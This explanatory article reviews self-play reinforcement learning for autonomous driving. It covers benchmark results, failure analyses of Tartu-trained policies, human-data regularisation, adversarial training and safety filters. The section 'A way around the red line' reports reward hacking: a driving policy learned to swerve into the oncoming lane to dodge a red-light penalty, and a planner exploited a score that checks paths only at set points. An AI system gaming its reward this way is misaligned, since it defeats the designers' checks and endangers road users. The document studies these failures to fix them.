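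The audit classed five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes as avoidable and at-fault. Each scene lasts only eight seconds, so the test amounts to 98 hours of driving, with one such collision about every 20 hours. The cars generally cover less than 100 metres per scene, so the total distance is below about 4,400 km and the average distance between avoidable collisions is below about 900 km.

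This is far below the 829,000 km that American drivers travel per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable because the scenes include many merges, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians, the simulator counts even the slightest contact, and aggressive IDM cars or perception errors contributed to some of the five. Still, we can infer little about safety per kilometre from a very low collision rate per scene.

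In CARLA, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 20 percent of the policy's infractions to pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road, 33 percent to gridlocks caused by CARLA's own traffic, and 16 percent to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights. The policy had learned to resolve most gridlocks among its own copies, so the gridlocks in CARLA may have occurred partly because CARLA's cars don't share its habits.

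### Three million kilometres among copies

The most striking number from Gigaflow is an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident here is any collision or departure from the road, which is a stricter standard than a crash reported to the police. But the test took place inside Gigaflow, in traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed the simulation to make driving safer:

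- All 50 drivers in each world had the same weights, with the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights at the top of their training ranges.
- The cars made 15 decisions a second instead of about three.
- The random disturbances to the cars' movement and the random traffic lights were gone.
- Each car received its own width and length with 10 cm added on every side, which built in a safety margin.
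- Vehicles were between 2 and 5.5 metres long, so there were no pedestrians and no long lorries.

The result therefore leaves out most of the hidden differences that made the training traffic difficult. Drivers' goals still varied and stayed hidden, but every driver weighed risks the same way. The distance and time figures also imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h.

The test shows that the policy rarely makes a mistake on its own over very long periods, which short scenes cannot show. This also makes Gigaflow useful as a traffic simulator. But the test doesn't measure how often the policy would crash among human drivers, because their unexpected actions could easily cause most of the crashes. Suppose that once every 1,000 km a person does something no copy would do, and the policy crashes in 1 percent of those cases. It would then crash once every 100,000 km, 30 times as often as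 among its copies.

### Real maps, roadworks and jaywalkers

In 2026, Wu and colleagues at the simulation company Applied Intuition addressed two of Gigaflow's weaknesses with TerraZero. Gigaflow's maps are synthetic, and its scenes contain no roadworks or crash sites. TerraZero uses recordings only for their road maps. For the main driving policy, they used nuPlan maps from four cities and had the simulator place traffic at random, so the policy never learned from a human driver's movements.

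The policy has about 3.5 million parameters and is trained with rewards similar to Gigaflow's. The simulator randomises the reward weights and handling for each car. In 30 percent of the vehicles, it hides the car's destination from the network, so that the policy learns to drive sensibly without one. The network receives information about other road users only up to 50 metres away, compared with 200 metres in Gigaflow. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, close a gap of 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, which leaves little time to judge a turn across oncoming traffic.

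TerraZero trains its policy in traffic that mixes copies of the policy with rule-based road users. The rule-based users include IDM cars in normal, assertive and cautious modes and cars driven by a planner similar to PDM-Closed. The simulator also adds parked and crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers and groups crossing at crosswalks. Wu and colleagues chose this mix partly to prevent the copies from learning behavior that works only among themselves.

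TerraZero scored 94.2 on val14, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. The difference is small. Four or five scenes going from complete failure to a perfect drive would account for it, since each adds 0.09 points. TerraZero scored 99.0 percent on the term for at-fault collisions, equivalent to about 11 fully penalised scenes compared with 18 for Gigaflow, but it made slightly less progress along its routes. The same trained policy also came first on InterPlan's unusual scenes. According to Wu and colleagues, it is the first fully learned policy to lead on both benchmarks.

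The InterPlan result shows that a learned policy can handle situations where planners tuned to ordinary traffic do badly. It is less clear that these situations were unfamiliar, because TerraZero had trained on roadworks, crash sites and jaywalkers, and on maps of the cities where the InterPlan scenes take place. Its training traffic also included cars driven by IDM, the driver model used for traffic in both tests. Gigaflow had not trained on nuPlan's maps or with its driver model, so its slightly lower score on val14 is arguably better evidence of robustness to new conditions. Wu and colleagues also chose reward weights for each benchmark, which adapts the driving style to the test without retraining.

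They also report that their policies can drive in left-hand traffic without explicit instruction. The map contains the direction of every lane, which is a strong cue for a policy that has learned to follow lane directions. The policy still has to handle turns with oncoming traffic on the other side. Gigaflow's policy probably had practice at this, since mirroring a town with right-hand traffic produces one with left-hand traffic.

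It is still uncertain whether other groups can match Gigaflow. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), researchers at the University of Tartu report working towards reproducing its results with open software. They made major changes to the training process, and their models fell short of Gigaflow's performance.

### How close did the tests come to human traffic?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their policy as driving "amidst recorded human drivers", but little of the recorded human behavior remains in the tests. In nuPlan, the other cars follow IDM, and the pedestrians and cyclists are replayed. In Waymax, the cars follow the routes people took, at speeds set by IDM. CARLA's traffic follows hand-written rules. The tests therefore show that the policy is robust to several kinds of driver absent from Gigaflow's training, but none of these drivers is a person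 reacting to the policy.

There is some reason for optimism in a smaller set of trials, in which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed the policy next to a scripted vehicle that either kept going steadily or did something else. The policy turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when it didn't. It avoided a car that cut in, overtook one that stopped, and briefly moved into the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater. These responses depend on what the other vehicle does, not on an assumption that it will act like a copy of the policy. The trials were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the policy would choose well.

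The nuPlan and Waymax scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds, so they end before a person would lose patience with a hesitant car. The CARLA routes take several minutes, but the other drivers follow fixed rules.

The policy also receives better information than a real car would. In CARLA, it gets the exact position of every road user and a perfect map, as does its hand-written rival. In nuPlan and Waymax, software has already turned the sensor recordings into lists of objects. In Waymax, one of the policy's waypoints is also where the human driver ended up eight seconds later, which no navigation system could supply. A policy that takes lists of objects as input cannot work directly from camera images. *SHRED* describes one remedy, which is to connect a policy trained by self-play to a separately trained vision network, as a system called TerraTransfer does.

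The main objection to pure self-play is that, even with perfect sensors, the policy may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people. *SPACeR* (2025) raises this concern about policies that maximize reward, and uses a model of human driving to keep the policy's behaviour closer to that of people. High scores in traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) do not answer the objection, because an odd but legal manoeuvre cannot confuse an IDM car, whereas a person who expects the policy's car to go first may brake too late when it stops.

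## How do self-play policies fail, and why?

A benchmark score shows how often a policy fails but not why, so someone has to watch recordings of the failures. Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen did this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* for two self-play policies. They trained the policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, their own city, where they hope to put such a policy on a real car. Some failures came from mistakes in the reward, which a designer can correct. Others came from self-play itself, because copies of the policy trained together had settled on habits that people do not share.

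### Training for one city

The Tartu map has 436 km of lanes. For each episode, the simulator picks a square 200 metres across, places 32 vehicles in it, adds parked cars and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths, and runs for 20 to 40 seconds. The reward closely follows Gigaflow's, including the random weights.

Sisask and colleagues trained two kinds of network, each for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. The Deep Sets network condenses the surrounding vehicles and road lines into a short summary and has a memory. The Transformer can relate every object to every other but uses only current information. The Deep Sets network trained on 630 years of driving and the slower Transformer on 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Both have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. For the tests, the researchers set every penalty weight to the top of its training range, which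 should produce careful driving.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, basic test routes: score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, basic test routes: share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| CARLA, LAV routes: score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, LAV routes: share of route completed | 52% | 80% | 99% |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes: score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes: share of route completed | 36% | 67% | 99% |
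| Waymax: score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax: scenes with a collision | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

CARLA's score is the share of the route that a car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each violation. On the LAV routes, the Transformer got much farther than the Deep Sets network but scored lower because it broke more rules. The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did across the three sets of routes. Its low CARLA scores come mainly from broken traffic rules and unfinished routes.

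Several differences could explain the gap to Gigaflow, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Network size may matter least, since larger networks made little difference in early experiments. The amount of training cannot be the whole explanation, because the Transformer did better than the Deep Sets network on Waymax after training on a tenth as much driving. Gigaflow also had an advantage in CARLA because it had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's towns. That advantage does not explain the gap on Waymax, where the roads were new to all three policies and the Transformer still collided five times as often as Gigaflow.

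### Rules that the reward left out

The Tartu map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated every such line as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing one without stopping. CARLA counts failing to stop at a stop sign as a violation even on an empty road.

The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the policy had to deal with. In another 24 percent, the policy stopped for someone, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14 percent, or about 16 cases, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The policy had no way to learn the stop-sign rule, which explains most of the violations, but the collision penalty alone should have taught it to give way in the dangerous cases.

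Gigaflow's policy almost never ran a stop sign in CARLA, which suggests that its reward penalised doing so. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list a penalty for running stop signs in their main text, but their definition of the reward penalises only crossing a stop line at a red light.

The reward also affects which parts of a scene a network uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared driving policies that had the same architecture and training data but different rewards. The share of attention on the planned route differed by a factor of two between policies trained with a minimal reward and those trained with a complete one. If the reward never depends on a stop line, training does little to make the network attend to it.

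### A way around the red line

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a vehicle loses points for touching the line while it is red. The line does not cover the oncoming lane, so the Transformer learned to swerve into that lane, around the line, and drive through the junction without a penalty.

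With the weights used in the tests, the policy loses 1 point for crossing the red line and about 0.25 points for each second it drives against the lane direction. This detour therefore carries a smaller penalty than running the light if it takes less than about four seconds. Waiting avoids both penalties but delays every later reward.

The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed 16 percent, or about 18, to this trick. In the other 84 percent, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction by then. Anyone who looked only at CARLA's total would mistake these cases for reckless driving and miss the 18 or so in which the car really was in the wrong lane at a red light.

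Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising any vehicle that drives through a junction while its light is red, whichever lane it uses. They are puzzled that Gigaflow had so few red-light violations because, as far as they can tell, it modelled lights much as they did.

Reward hacking can also occur without self-play. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar loophole in a score that compares a planned path with paths rated by people. The score checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so a policy trained on it could wander between those points without lowering its score. The fix was to check the path every second during training. In both cases, the designers measured driving at only a few points and left the rest unchecked.

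### Unfamiliar turns and road edges

The Tartu policies left the planned route in 45 percent of CARLA scenarios, usually by taking the wrong direction at a junction. This often seemed to happen when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17 percent of scenarios the car got stuck, sometimes partway through a tight turn that it had room to complete. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were too different from those in Tartu. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by training the same network on CARLA's roads and checking whether it still gets stuck.

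There is better evidence that an unfamiliar vehicle causes trouble. CARLA's cars respond to steering and throttle in a more complicated way than those in the training simulator. The policies steered them too much or too little and made no meaningful progress until training included random variations of up to 10 percent in the strength of both responses, hidden from the network.

In about a third of the 56 failures inspected on Waymax, the car hit the road edge, by driving too close to it or by turning away so sharply that the car's rear swung into the edge. In a fifth, another vehicle appeared in front of the car or inside it, which is a simulator error. Most of the rest involved passing too closely, hitting a vehicle that braked, or moving into someone else's lane.

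Not all self-play policies have trouble at the road edge. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a car that starts close to the edge and needs a slow, careful turn to stay on the road. The policy trained by self-play recovers, while the one trained to imitate people drifts off. Such positions are common in self-play but rare in recordings of competent drivers. This is only one illustrated case, but it suggests that the Tartu failures are due more to that particular training than to self-play in general.

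### Waiting for the other car to give way

The Tartu policies also got stuck while overtaking. A policy pulls out to pass a vehicle and meets an oncoming car. Both brake in time, but then neither moves, because CARLA's scripted cars do not back up or squeeze past, and the policy does nothing to resolve the situation either.

The Transformer's collisions support the same conclusion. It was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles on the CARLA routes. Two happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop, three happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane, and five were side-swipes. In the other five, a scripted car hit it from behind or head-on, or the route began with the cars already touching. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Valiente and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about policies trained among conservative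 drivers, but in self-play the accommodating drivers are copies of the policy.

### Who goes first?

Sisask and colleagues staged 63 conflicts on the Tartu map to test whether the Transformer had learned right of way. In each, the policy drove two vehicles toward a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a yield line. The vehicles would have collided if both had kept their speed.

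There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road, which had priority, yielded in 59 percent of cases. With 63 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 71 percent, so the result is consistent with priority having no influence. The researchers then hid the yield lines from the network and repeated the test. The outcome changed in only one case, in which the side-road vehicle yielded only after its line was hidden. The copies must have used other cues to decide which went first, perhaps their speeds and distances from the junction.

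A simple calculation shows how such a habit can form. Suppose a driver scores 1 for going first, 0.9 for waiting while the other goes, 0.5 if both wait, and −3 in a crash. If the car on the side road goes with probability p, the car on the main road can expect

going: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3) = 1 − 4p

waiting: (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4p

A main-road car does better by going than by waiting only if the side-road car pushes in less than about 11 percent of the time. If side-road cars happen to push in more often than that early in training, main-road cars learn to wait. This makes pushing in safer, so side-road cars do it more, and the habit becomes fixed. If they had pushed in less often, the opposite habit could have formed in the same way. Both habits avoid crashes and give the two drivers a total of 1.9 points, so the reward does not favour the one in the traffic code.

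A person on the main road, however, expects to go first. If the policy on the side road has learned to go too, they crash unless one brakes in time. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trace the problem to a reward that specifies too little about how to reach the goal. Many ways of driving then earn the same reward, so self-play may settle on one that is effective but alien to people. Researchers had already seen this in games that require coordination, such as the card game Hanabi.

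An early experiment produced some conventions that human drivers share and some that they don't. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained vehicles to reach their destinations quickly without crashing. At a junction, the vehicle that arrived first also left first about 85 percent of the time. On a highway, faster vehicles gathered in the right-hand lane, whereas countries that drive on the right keep the left lane for overtaking. The vehicles also learned to obey traffic lights, which they received as numbers without colours. To present the results, Pal and colleagues had to work out after each training run which number the vehicles treated as red.

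Pal and colleagues took their results as a sign that road rules could emerge without anyone programming them. This seems right for rules that help each driver whatever the others do. In 128 staged scenarios where the Tartu policy had to change lanes before a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. But a rule such as "the main road goes first" works only if everyone follows the same version.

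### Pedestrians who never hesitate

The Tartu reward penalizes hitting pedestrians but has no term for giving way to them. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39 percent. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the policy stopped before the crosswalk in 14 percent of cases, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15 percent, and drove across behind them in 71 percent.

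Sisask and colleagues' yielding rate of 85 percent is generous because it counts passing behind a pedestrian as yielding. Pedestrians in the simulator follow fixed paths and never stop, turn back or jump aside, so a policy can learn to pass just behind them at no risk. Real pedestrians sometimes do these things, often because a car is coming towards them.

### One careless driver is enough

In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, 49 percent of collisions involved a careless driver, meaning one whose collision weight was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 19 percent of all vehicle pairs contain such a driver.

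| Collision weights of the two vehicles | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collisions relative to share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 8 |
| One below 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither below 0.1 | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

A pair with one careless driver therefore collided almost four times as often as a pair with none. Sisask and colleagues found that when one driver's weight was low, the other's made little difference. They suggest that one driver can do only a limited amount to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation. The figures may exaggerate the effect, because a collision ended a vehicle's run only if its weight was at least 0.5, so careless drivers could crash again. Even so, a policy can look very safe among careful copies of itself and still be unable to make up for another driver's mistakes.

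### Too bold or too timid

Other recent studies confirm that self-play policies coordinate poorly with unfamiliar drivers, but they disagree about how. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy whose only rewards were +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. In 10,000 scenes, it collided in 1.0 percent when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7 percent among replayed human drivers. Replayed drivers cannot react, which explains part of the rise, but the policy was at fault in 2.1 percent of the scenes. It drove much faster than people do, cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps. Discounting future rewards encourages the policy to hurry, whereas people are usually content to arrive on time.

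*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite. It tested a self-play policy in 1,000 busy scenes with eight kinds of traffic each. The policy caused a collision in 3.8 percent of the runs but ran out of time in 23.1 percent, typically because it kept yielding or was stuck in a deadlock. This matches the standoffs in the Tartu study. The policy had a richer reward, with terms for safety, comfort and target speed, and was run in a "normal" style. An aggressive style raised its score from 59 to 70, but also raised the share of runs with an at-fault collision from 3.8 to 4.4 percent.

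Some of these timeouts may only reflect slow driving. Each run lasts about nine seconds, and the goal comes from the recording of a human driver. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, who designed the benchmark and its driving styles, even the aggressive style has a target speed that only approaches the average in the recordings. A car in the normal style could therefore miss the deadline without being stuck. The two studies are compatible if whether a policy that misreads other drivers pushes ahead or waits depends on its reward.

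Sisask and colleagues see two ways forward: larger networks with longer training, and explicit guidance through extra reward terms or human driving data. Longer training alone may not fix the conventions. Distelzweig and colleagues tested self-play policies at intervals during 100 billion steps of training. The rate of at-fault collisions stayed close to zero among copies of the policy, but among IDM cars it was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. Wei and colleagues gave their policy another billion steps of ordinary self-play, which fixed only 4.9 percent of the timeouts in busy scenes, though the extra steps added just 1 percent to its training.

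## Which training methods make a policy more robust, and at what cost?

More self-play does little to remove habits that a policy shares only with its copies. Researchers have therefore tried adding human driving data to the training, filling the simulated road with dangerous drivers, checking the policy's actions before the car carries them out, and training the policy on stored data. Reward conditioning and training among varied drivers require the least, since they only need a wider range of settings in the simulator. The other methods reduce progress or require more data or computation.

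### Adding human data to self-play

The obvious way to use human data is to train a network to imitate it, but such networks often drive badly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained one on 30 minutes of driving. It reached its goal in about half of all cases and collided in 12 to 14 percent. They then used this network as a reference for a second policy, which learned by self-play and lost points for departing from the reference:

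objective = expected return − λ · D

D = Σ τ(a|o) · log(τ(a|o) / π(a|o))

Here π(a|o) is the probability that the policy takes action a after observation o, τ(a|o) is the probability that the imitation network takes it, and the sum covers all actions. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy gives less probability to actions that people would take. The weight λ sets how much D counts in training. Cornelisse and Vinitsky built the method on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and called it human-regularised PPO.

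Suppose the imitation network gives way at a side road 90 percent of the time and drives on the other 10 percent. D is then 0.37 for a policy that gives way half the time and 3.8 for one that gives way 1 percent of the time. With λ at 0.075, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.29. These penalties are small, but they are enough to favour the human habit when two opposite right-of-way habits earn the same reward.

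Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained driving policies on 200 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on 10,000 others. The collision rate of the policy trained without human data rose from 8.9 percent among copies of itself to 27.3 percent among replayed human drivers. With human data, the rate rose from 6.4 to 14.7 percent. But the policy trained with human data left the road more often, in 9.3 percent of cases compared with 7.0 percent, partly because it copied some of the imitation network's mistakes.

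*SPACeR* uses a much stronger reference, a model trained on the full Waymo dataset that receives the whole scene rather than one driver's view. It also reverses the divergence, so the policy is penalised for actions that are unlikely under the reference. This penalty raised a score for similarity to recorded driving from 0.70 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate reward for likely actions did not help. The quality of the reference made little difference, as one that scored only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. Similarity is only indirect evidence of robustness. For example, a car scored lower for legally driving straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

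### Half an hour of demonstrations, 50,000 scenes

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues went back to a small imitation network but trained for 20 billion decisions, up from 140 million in the 2024 study. In 10,000 ordinary scenes with replayed human drivers, 30 minutes of demonstrations cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. Among the remaining collisions, the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises, fell from 23 to 2 percent.

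Adding human data hardly changed the share of scenes that the policy completed without a collision or leaving the road, which was 96.7 percent without the data and 96.8 percent with it. Collisions fell, but departures from the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Ten minutes of demonstrations was too little, because it reduced at-fault collisions to 1.4 percent but raised total collisions from 2.7 to 3.9 percent.

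Cornelisse and colleagues also varied the number of training scenes, each of which supplies a road map, starting positions and destinations, but no human driving to imitate. They tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths, with the other road users either replayed or driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The table gives the percentage of runs with an at-fault collision, in which the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

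| Training scenes | Replay, no human data | Replay, 30 minutes | Replay, 3 hours | IDM, no human data | IDM, 30 minutes | IDM, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 33.1 | 37.3 |
| 100 | 29.9 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

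The number of scenes had a much larger effect than the human data. With 30 minutes of demonstrations, increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut the at-fault rate among replayed drivers by a factor of 13. At 50,000 scenes, adding the demonstrations roughly halved that rate. The demonstrations helped less among IDM cars, and at 10,000 scenes they had no clear benefit.

Three hours of demonstrations did worse than 30 minutes in every row of the replay test and in four of the five rows with IDM. The three-hour imitation network drove better on its own, so a poorer network cannot be the reason. It may have been more certain of its actions, which would have penalized the policy more for departing from its mistakes, but Cornelisse and colleagues say the role of such properties is still unclear. The difference could also be due to chance, since they list a single random seed for training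 and the 2,000 test runs cover only 200 different scenes. At 50,000 scenes, the difference in the replay test was only 0.2 points, and 30 hours of demonstrations gave the lowest rate, 2.1 percent. A cautious reading is that demonstrations beyond the first half hour add little.

The method needs little computation, taking 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. But the 30-minute figure covers only the driving that the network imitates, while the 50,000 scenes come from nine-second recordings that total 125 hours. The policy also drives more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, though this brings it closer to the human pace.

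The demonstrations and the replayed drivers both come from Waymo's recordings, so the test doesn't show whether half an hour of driving from one place would help in another. Training against replayed drivers also favours policies that specialise in driving among them. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies this way, the at-fault rate was 0.2 to 0.3 percent among recorded drivers but 0.8 to 1.2 percent among copies of themselves, which react to other vehicles.

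### Training against the worst driver

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies. Adversarial training creates them by letting the policy practise against a network that steers nearby cars towards crashes, like the one Feng and colleagues used for testing:

max over θ, min over ψ: J(π_θ, E_ψ)

J is the driving policy's expected return, θ denotes its parameters, and E_ψ is the traffic produced by an adversary with parameters ψ. The adversary learns to produce the traffic that lowers the return most, and the policy learns to maximize its return in that traffic.

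*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a loop in which the adversary keeps producing new scenes for the latest version of the policy, so the policy can't adapt to a fixed set. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler method that trains a policy among IDM cars, trains an adversary against it, and then trains a new policy against that adversary. The final test uses the same adversary, so it can't show whether the new policy would cope with a different kind of dangerous driver.

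An adversary without limits can also teach a policy to be far too cautious. Suppose a car earns 1 point for driving through a junction and 0.5 for stopping well short of it, and a crash costs 3 points. If the adversary can ram any car that enters the junction, and does so with probability q, then driving through is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q

Once q exceeds 12.5 percent, stopping is better, so the policy learns to stop. It then loses half its reward in normal traffic, where nobody rams it. If the adversary can also hit the stopped car, every action ends in a crash and the policy cannot learn which is better.

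In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) required that at least one policy could get through each scene safely. Nobody can check every possible policy, so they used a hand-written expert driver instead. They fine-tuned the network that generates the dangerous cars' paths to prefer paths the expert survives. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, but the scenes remained dangerous, with the average shortest time to collision staying at 0.58 seconds.

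They also trained a network to predict how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and used its predictions to choose harder scenes more often. The crash rates below come from 98 test scenes, with standard deviations given for normal traffic.

| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Steps until crashes fell below 16% |
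|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% | 73.7% | Not reached |
| Ordinary adversary | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% | 75.7% | 950,000 |
| Solvable scenes | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 693,000 |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by predicted difficulty | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% | 79.3% | 564,000 |

Making the scenes solvable reduced crashes in normal traffic by only about one point, less than the variation between runs. This is unsurprising, since 96 percent of the original generator's scenes were already solvable. Choosing scenes by difficulty seems to have helped more. There is little sign of excessive caution, because even the ordinary adversary raised route completion. The 41 percent reduction in training steps does not count the work of preparing the expert's preferences and training the predictor.

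The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scene is solvable. It has every other car's exact future path, so it may avoid crashes that a driver who has to predict those paths could not. Its emergency responses are limited to braking and accelerating, so it may fail where swerving would work. A policy that crashes in 12 percent of normal scenes is far from usable, although some of those crashes are probably with replayed cars that could not react.

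### A teacher that must solve its own problems

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, replaced the fixed expert with a teacher that learns alongside the student. In ordinary self-play, the copies learn to cooperate and the traffic becomes uneventful. Here, the two policies have different goals:

1. The teacher controls some cars in a scene and the student controls the rest. The teacher gains a point for each of the student's cars that collides.
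2. The scene runs again. The teacher's cars repeat their movements, and the teacher now also drives the student's cars. It loses a point for each collision.
3. Both policies also earn reward for staying close to recorded human driving.

If the student crashes and the teacher then avoids the crash, the teacher earns 1 point. An unavoidable crash earns 1 − 1 = 0 points because the teacher crashes too, and a scene that the student handles easily also earns 0. The teacher therefore gains nothing by producing either kind. The other cars must repeat their movements on the teacher's turn, because a teacher that controls every car could otherwise make them easier to avoid than they were for the student.

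Zhang and colleagues tested the student on recorded highway traffic and on more than 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking.

| Version of the teacher's reward | Collisions, normal highway | Collisions, emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable and realistic | 0% | 8.8% |
| Realistic only | 1.75% | 2.1% |
| Solvable only | 2.3% | 18.6% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 16.4% |

Without the requirement that scenes be solvable, the student became so cautious that it made extreme evasive manoeuvres in normal traffic. This caution helped in emergencies, where the student crashed only a quarter as often. If the two rates are comparable, the version with both terms crashes less overall as long as emergencies make up less than about 21 percent of scenes, and they are far rarer than that on real roads. Without the realism term, the scenes became so extreme that practising them helped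 little even in emergencies.

Training on solvable scenes still made one driving system too cautious. Zhang and colleagues used the teacher to generate training data for two other systems that work from laser-scanner data. Neither system collided in the emergencies, whereas the same systems trained on ordinary highway data collided in more than half of them. One kept its normal pace on the highway, but the other, which represents traffic as areas that are probably occupied rather than as separate vehicles, covered about a third less distance than when trained on ordinary data. How much this training data slows highway driving therefore depends on the system that learns from it.

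These studies measure whether the trained car avoids crashes, but not whether it makes room for other drivers. A cooperative policy trained against an adversary could learn that slowing down for a merging car leads to an attack. Training would need to limit how often the adversary takes advantage of a car that yields, or the policy might stop yielding.

### Planning for errors in sensing and messages

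The same worst-case reasoning applies to errors in what a car observes. The policy then maximises its return under the most harmful error up to a set size:

max over π, min over |e| ≤ ε: J(π, o + e)

Here o is the true observation, e is the error and ε is the largest error the designer allows for. Suppose a merging car needs a gap of 10 metres, and its estimate of each neighbour's position may be wrong by up to two metres. In the worst case, both errors make the gap look larger than it is, so the car must wait until it measures a gap of 14 metres. In Valiente and colleagues' study, aggressive drivers leave gaps of about 12 metres at 20 m/s. A policy that plans for the worst case would usually not merge into these gaps, even though most are long enough.

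*Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a max-min objective to a related problem, limited training data. Its vehicles learn a model of how traffic responds and plan pessimistically where the model is uncertain. The method aims to guarantee that, with high probability, the policy will be close to the best one. This protects against gaps in the data, but a late message is a different kind of error, which can be addressed more directly by including delays in training, as Smith and Ahmad did. Training with delays reduces progress less than planning for the worst case does, but leaves the policy unprepared for failures longer than those it trained with.

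### What a safety filter can guarantee

A filter can prevent collisions without retraining the policy. It may remove dangerous actions before the policy chooses, replace a dangerous choice with something like full braking, or change the choice as little as possible. Filters of the last kind often use a *control barrier function*. Let h be a safety margin, such as the distance to the next car minus a minimum clearance. The filter finds the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

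h(next step) ≥ (1 − c) · h(now)

where c, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the car may use up in one step. As long as such an action exists, h never falls below zero.

Such an action may not exist. For example, a car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 m/s needs 33 metres to stop if it can brake at 6 m/s². If it makes ten decisions a second, it travels two metres per step at that speed. With c at 0.1 and the minimum clearance ignored, the rule lets the car keep its speed until the gap falls to 20 metres, which is too late to stop. With c at 0.03, the car can always stop in time, but it has to start slowing 67 metres away, twice the distance it needs.

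Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solve this problem by looking further ahead. At every step, their filter simulates all vehicles braking to a standstill along their routes and sets h to the smallest margin at any point in the simulation. If braking is safe now, it will still be safe at the next step, so the filter always has at least one safe action.

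Their filter also uses the exact shape of each car. Many other filters treat cars as discs, and a disc that covers a car five metres long and two metres wide has a diameter of 5.4 metres. Two such discs overlap when the cars are side by side in ordinary lanes, so a filter that uses discs would stop cars that could pass each other safely.

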